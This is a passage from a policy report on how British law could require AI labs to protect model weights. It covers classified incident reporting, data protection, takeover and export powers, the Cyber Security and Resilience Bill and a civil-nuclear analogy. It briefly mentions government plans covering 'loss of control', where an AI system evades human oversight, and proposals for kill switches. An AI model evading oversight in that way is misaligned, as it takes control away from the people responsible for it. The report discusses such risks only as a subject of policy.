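| 4 | The security team in California | Technical details that Dstl has agreed to release |
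| 5 | The UK data protection regulator, if the breach puts people's personal data at risk | What happened to the personal data, without classified details |
| 6 | The parent's lawyers and auditors, and investors if the law requires it | Wording agreed with Dstl |

The Ministry of Defence requires the immediate reports to Dstl and the reporting point, and to the police where appropriate. The rest of the sequence is a sensible plan rather than a published rule, and some deadlines may overlap. For example, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator about a reportable breach, even if Dstl hasn't finished its inquiry.

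The ministry's policy gives the reporting point's telephone number for working hours only. The lab should agree an out-of-hours contact with Dstl.

At 8am in London it is midnight in San Francisco, so Dstl has about eight hours to approve a message before most of the California team starts work. A short message could tell the team what to do without describing the classified material: "Treat this account as compromised since 11pm Monday, London time, and send your findings to London." The team can then send its logs to London, where cleared responders compare them with the classified logs.

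If the evidence is sent to London, the responders there may be fewer and less experienced than the team in California, and could miss a pattern that a specialist in California would recognise. If they find malicious software on a machine in the room, Dstl could check that the file contains no radar data and then release a copy. Flying in a cleared American expert would take too long because of the visit procedure.

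### Designing the room to avoid the clash

Separate systems solve much of the problem. The room should have its own logs and monitoring software, so that nothing goes to California automatically. If the accreditor allows it, a one-way link could bring in the American team's descriptions of new attacks without letting anything out. The lab should also keep project plans and staff lists off shared drives, because the company's search tools and AI assistants may index them.

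British-held encryption keys help only if the right organisation holds them. If the lab's British subsidiary has the keys, the parent might be able to order it to hand them over, or replace directors who refused. An American court could decide that this power amounts to control. If Dstl holds the keys, the parent cannot supply a readable copy of the disks because nobody in the group can unlock them.

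Under this arrangement, someone from Dstl would have to unlock the machines whenever they restarted, and losing the keys could mean losing the work. The keys would protect the data only while the machines were off.

The lab will need security-cleared responders in London before anything goes wrong. Keeping one on duty at all hours would take at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and most full-time employees work fewer than 40. A small project could instead have three people take turns on call, perhaps with help from a British security company with cleared staff. Dstl would need to approve the company in advance.

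The contract should name who can authorise a release of information outside office hours and include a draft of the message to the American team in California. The lab could test the plan by simulating a breach with harmless files and measuring how long approval takes. If it takes two days, the American team will be tempted to ask a friend in London for an unofficial answer.

### Personal data and staff screening

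Badge records, login times and names are personal data, so UK data protection law applies when a London lab sends them to its American parent or the parent views them remotely. According to Murray's answer, Britain has approved certain transfers to the United States under an extension to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and organisations must use other safeguards for the rest. The lab should check that its arrangement covers employees' data before an incident.

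A disclosure can meet these rules and still be unlawful under the secrecy rules. For example, sending California a list of everyone who enters the radar room could break the FSC policy even with the correct data protection paperwork.

Even if the Data Access Agreement removes other obstacles to a US demand for personal data, a British company needs its own legal basis for handing the data over. The Justice Department has complained that some UK providers were "reluctant to comply" for this reason, and in 2025 the British government planned to clarify the law. Parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Ashurst's *Data Bytes 63* (2026), so a lab should take advice on the current position rather than rely on older guidance.

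Employers can screen staff in Britain, but they need a lawful reason, must tell people what they are doing and should collect no more than the job requires. Consent is usually a poor basis because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Checking criminal records needs additional justification. A lab therefore should not apply its American background checks unchanged to everyone in London, and it should assess the effect on staff before scoring them as possible insider threats.

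The lab should keep vetting results and its own BPSS checks in London and give only a few people access. Telling a manager in California whether a researcher has passed vetting would disclose personal data and might reveal that the site is cleared. London staff should do so only if the manager is on the list agreed with ISAC and needs to know.

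## Legal powers to require protection without a contract

No British law currently lets ministers order an AI lab to guard its model weights to a particular standard merely because losing them would be dangerous. Ministers have powers over takeovers, exports, spying and essential services, and some of these powers affect labs without a classified contract. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in its last stages in Parliament, would add to these powers.

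| Power | Trigger | What it can require | Weights held abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of a company or asset, with a possible risk to national security | Conditions on the deal, or a ban | Covered if the company does business in the UK, but only for risks the deal creates |
| Export controls | Someone sends listed technology out of the UK | A licence, with conditions | Not covered unless they leave from the UK |
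| National Security Act 2023: spying offences | Someone takes secrets for a foreign power | Nothing from the lab | Sometimes covered |
| National Security Act 2023: prohibited places | Ministers declare a site | Nothing from the lab; outsiders must keep away | Not covered |
| Critical infrastructure status | The government adds a sector to its list | Nothing by itself | Not covered |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | A company runs an essential service or supplies one | Security measures and incident reports; customers may have to drop a supplier | Partly covered |

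### Takeovers and the 2014 sale of DeepMind

Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers can "call in" a deal for review. A buyer usually gains control of a company under the Act by passing 25%, 50% or 75% of its shares or votes, but ministers can also review a smaller stake that gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. The Act also covers assets, including information and techniques with economic value, so it could cover a sale or licence of model weights. In 2022 ministers used this part of the Act to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

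Ministers cannot use the Act to reopen Google's purchase of DeepMind because it applies only to deals from 12 November 2020 onwards. Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 was late enough for the Act to apply, but ministers have only six months to call in a deal after learning of it, and Google announced the merger publicly. Ministers probably can't call in this year's shift of authority over Gemini to California either, since moving managers is not an acquisition, although a transfer of code or weights from a British Alphabet company to an American one might count as one.

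Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund bought 26% of OpenAI. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 would cover the deal because OpenAI has British customers, even though both parties are foreign. Ministers could approve it on condition that nobody from the fund had access to the weights, and the condition could apply to OpenAI's conduct in Texas. A company that broke the condition could be fined £10m or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. But the conditions have to address the risk from the fund, so ministers could not use the deal to make OpenAI defend its weights against Russian hackers.

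### Exports from London

UK export controls require a licence to send listed military and dual-use technology abroad, whether on a drive or over the internet. The list appears to have no entry for model weights, but ministers could add one. If they did, DeepMind would need a licence to send a covered model from London to California. It would probably get one easily, though the licence might set conditions on who received the model and what records DeepMind kept.

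A lab that keeps no model weights in Britain would have nothing to license under UK export controls. Sending weights from Texas to London is a US export. Britain also has no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so a lab can usually show technology to a foreign colleague in London without a licence. The main exception is technology that the lab knows or suspects will help a foreign weapons of mass destruction programme.

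### What the National Security Act punishes

The trade secrets offence in the National Security Act carries up to 14 years in prison, but if the whole theft happens outside the UK, it applies only if a British person or company possessed or controlled the secret. Hackers overseas who copied Gemini from a server in Iowa might not be committing this offence if Google LLC alone controlled that copy.

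Obtaining or disclosing "protected information" for a foreign power is more serious and can lead to a life sentence. Information is protected if someone restricts access to protect the UK's safety or interests, or would reasonably be expected to. It does not have to be classified. Weights that could help someone make a nerve agent might qualify, even if the lab keeps them secret for business reasons. No court appears to have decided whether a commercial AI model counts.

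Ministers can also declare a site a prohibited place because of the information or technology there. Police could then order people away, and anyone who entered with reason to know it was off limits could be imprisoned for up to six months. This might suit a remote data centre but would be awkward for an office with a shared lobby and frequent visitors. The lab would still decide who could access the model weights.

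### Data centres, suppliers and the new Bill

The government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave operators closer support from officials but no new legal duties. The Bill would create such duties. According to a Lords debate carried by Westminster Brief, data centres above certain thresholds "will be regulated as essential services". As introduced, the Bill set the main threshold at 1 megawatt of computing equipment and the threshold for a company's private data centre at 10 megawatts. At the ratio planned for Loughton, 1 megawatt is enough for roughly 450 chips. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to let Ofcom include smaller sites whose failure would seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

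A data centre operator would mainly have to protect the systems behind its own service, such as power, cooling and door controls. Cloud companies have separate duties under 2018 regulations, which the Bill amends. Those duties are probably the closest British law comes to requiring protection for the London copies of Claude, and they apply to Amazon rather than Anthropic.

The Bill would also tighten incident reporting. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that a regulated company would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would cover breaches that don't interrupt the service, which matters because a thief can copy weights without interrupting it. If hackers copied Claude from Amazon's London data centres, Amazon would probably have to report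 it and then warn any customers likely to have been harmed. Anthropic is the supplier in that arrangement, so its contract with Amazon should entitle it to a warning too.

A lab could come under the Bill itself as a "critical supplier", a company whose failure could disrupt an essential service and seriously affect the country. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that this could happen to a developer anywhere in the world if an energy company or data centre used its model. The lab would then have duties covering the systems it relied on to supply the model, possibly including servers in America. But regulators would choose suppliers by the disruption they could cause, so a lab whose model no essential service used would not qualify, however dangerous the model was.

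Ministers also want power over suppliers' customers. Woollacott (2026) reported in August, in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, that the plans included a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. The government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* would let ministers order a provider of essential services to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's product if it might endanger national security. The supplier could be based abroad, the order could require action abroad, and ministers could make the provider keep it secret. British telecoms companies are already removing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks under a similar law.

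This power could stop a British electricity company using Claude, which would give Anthropic a commercial reason to improve its security, but it could not make Anthropic secure its weights in Indiana. Before imposing such a ban, ministers would have to connect poor security at Anthropic with a risk to the electricity company's systems. They might argue that thieves could study a stolen copy of the model to find ways to manipulate the version the company used.

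The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. All these powers remain provisional until both Houses agree on the text.

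### What ministers announced on 12 October

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out the government's plans for AI risks in a speech and a written statement. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) argued that the government should not rely on AI companies alone to judge and control the dangers of their own products. He offered to consider changes to the Bill that would help officials find out about near misses, reduce AI risks across organisations and investigate serious incidents. The Cabinet Office added that these changes would cover "loss of control", where an AI system evades human oversight.

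Narayan focused mostly on protecting hospitals, power and water from AI. He also announced plans for responding to AI agents that cause serious harm, and more use of AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Neither the statement nor the press release proposed a duty to protect model weights from theft. The most relevant promise may be to explore British hardware for verifying claims about AI systems, because similar technology might one day show which chips are running a particular model.

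A week later the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it would help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that consultation and later regulations would settle the details. Smith describes a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere, test their systems, make them run tests and punish those that refuse. Smith opposes the clause and may be describing its widest possible use. Under either description, an inspector looking into a theft might be able to ask how the lab had stored its weights. Neither mentions a security standard that the lab would have to meet beforehand.

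In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that some peers had gone further and asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta also wanted the Bill to consider kill switches, according to Muncaster. Such a switch might stop a model on the lab's own servers, but a stolen copy would keep running. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a clause entitled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". This clause is closer to what protecting weights would need, although AISI has said it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

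### How the law makes nuclear companies protect secrets

Britain already requires one private industry, civil nuclear, to protect its secrets even without a government contract. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, the operator of a civil nuclear site must write a security plan, get it approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and follow it. The ONR also inspects the site and decides which clearances it will accept for sensitive posts.

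The regulations also cover companies that hold sensitive nuclear information away from nuclear sites. The regulator's list of these suppliers is called List N, by analogy with List X. A supplier usually receives the information through a contract with a nuclear operator, but its legal duty comes from holding the information. It must guard the information against loss and theft, follow the regulator's directions and report security problems.

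The definition of sensitive nuclear information is the most useful part for AI. It includes information that could help someone enrich uranium, whoever developed or paid for it. So Urenco, which enriches uranium in Cheshire and is partly owned by German energy companies, cannot treat its centrifuge designs as an ordinary business secret. Parliament judged the technology too dangerous to let its owner decide how to protect it.

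The regulator can prosecute companies that break these duties. Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, pleaded guilty to cyber security failings from 2019 to 2023, and in October 2024 a court fined it £332,500. The regulator found no evidence that attackers had exploited the weaknesses. The duties therefore have legal force, but a company can still break them for years under a specialist regulator, and a fine of that size would matter very little to Alphabet.

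### What a law for AI labs would have to define

Mitch and colleagues sketch an American scheme that resembles the nuclear one. Developers would register their high-risk models, and a regulator would sort them into tiers. Each lab would submit a security plan for approval and then face inspections, audits and attempted break-ins by government testers. A lab that kept failing could have its operations suspended. A British law would need answers to some further questions:

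| Question | Civil nuclear answer | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected? | Enrichment technology and sensitive details of nuclear sites | Setting a threshold for models, and deciding whether it includes snapshots, adapters and know-how |
| Who has the duty? | The site operator and others who hold the information | At DeepMind, different Alphabet companies may employ the staff, own the weights and run the servers |
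| How strong must security be? | As strong as the approved plan requires | Choosing a level such as SL3 or SL4 and updating it as attackers improve |
| Who needs vetting? | People in posts the regulator considers sensitive | Many researchers have not lived in Britain for long |
| Who enforces it? | The Office for Nuclear Regulation | NPSA has no enforcement powers, and AISI has no experience of inspecting sites |

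The threshold would be hard to get right. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that the model learns from. A model that uses all of its 1 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 calculations, 12 times the threshold. One with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^22, about 1/170 of the threshold, even if its developer had trained it to design toxins. A British law would therefore need to consider what a model can do as well as its size, and AISI could supply the tests.

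Parliament should also avoid accepting a certificate designed for ordinary businesses as proof that a lab is secure. A proposal from Lord Clement-Jones, listed by UK Parliament, would normally treat companies as meeting the matching duties in the Bill if they are certified to Cyber Essentials Plus or ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, though regulators could challenge this in individual cases. This might save a water company a lot of paperwork, but neither certificate shows that a lab could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

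Weights stored in America need a different approach. A law could bar anyone in Britain from opening a covered model's files unless the systems holding them meet the British standard. This would regulate what people do in London, wherever the files are stored. The lab could then give a British regulator evidence that its American data centres meet the standard, or end its London staff's access to the weights.

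### The arguments for and against compulsion

Supporters of compulsion can cite Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, who says AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A law would not change that, because SL5 may be out of reach for now. But a legal duty to reach SL3 or SL4 would block cheaper attacks and make the remaining ones more expensive for states.

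Mitch and colleagues add that competition between labs and differences in their promises raise doubts about self-regulation. In the industries they studied, overseers set security rules because they did not trust market forces to produce enough protection. Anthropic has already rewritten its security policy once. A lab has good reason to guard an asset worth billions, and can change its defences faster than Parliament can change a law. But it would not bear most of the harm if terrorists used a stolen model, so it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

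Compulsory vetting could drive away foreign researchers, who might wait months for a clearance or never qualify. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein raised a similar worry about the American order in June. The law could reduce this problem by requiring clearance only for people able to copy the weights or switch off the safeguards. In the earlier example of 200 staff, 120 would need no clearance once the lab had removed access they didn't use. The other 80 would still need it, including any researcher who had arrived in Britain only a year before.

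Security rules would also slow some research. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that "Defense must enable progress, not cause paralysis", and warned against heavy-handed regulation. She was discussing AI rules generally, but her point also applies to researchers who need direct access to weights. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep out small firms, and suggest matching the rules to each company's risk and resources. A start-up with an ordinary model might then have no new duties, but a frontier lab would still work somewhat more slowly, and ministers should admit that.

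A legal duty to protect models could also make AI research less open. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, has long argued that open publication makes AI safer because more people can examine it. The three London labs already keep their best models secret, so outsiders would lose little from a duty to guard unpublished weights. A duty that covered know-how would be much more restrictive, because researchers might need permission to give a talk or publish a paper, and academics would learn less about how the models work.

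Smith worries that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation already delays them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. Those figures concern products rather than research jobs, so they are weak evidence that a security law would make a lab leave. OpenAI and Anthropic have also just committed to large London offices. However, a lab could keep its London office and still avoid much of the law by moving its most sensitive work to California, as Google has already done with control of Gemini.

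Even a good British law would have little direct effect on American systems. A critic quoted in Kelly's headline said the proposed kill switch "only solves half the problem", because British companies rely on foreign technology. Governments dealt with a similar difficulty in the nuclear industry by treaty. When Urenco's owners wanted to build an enrichment plant in the United States, the British, Dutch and German governments signed an agreement with Washington in 1992 that covered protection of the centrifuge technology. Britain had more to bargain with then, because the Americans wanted European technology on their soil, whereas most frontier AI weights are already in the United States.
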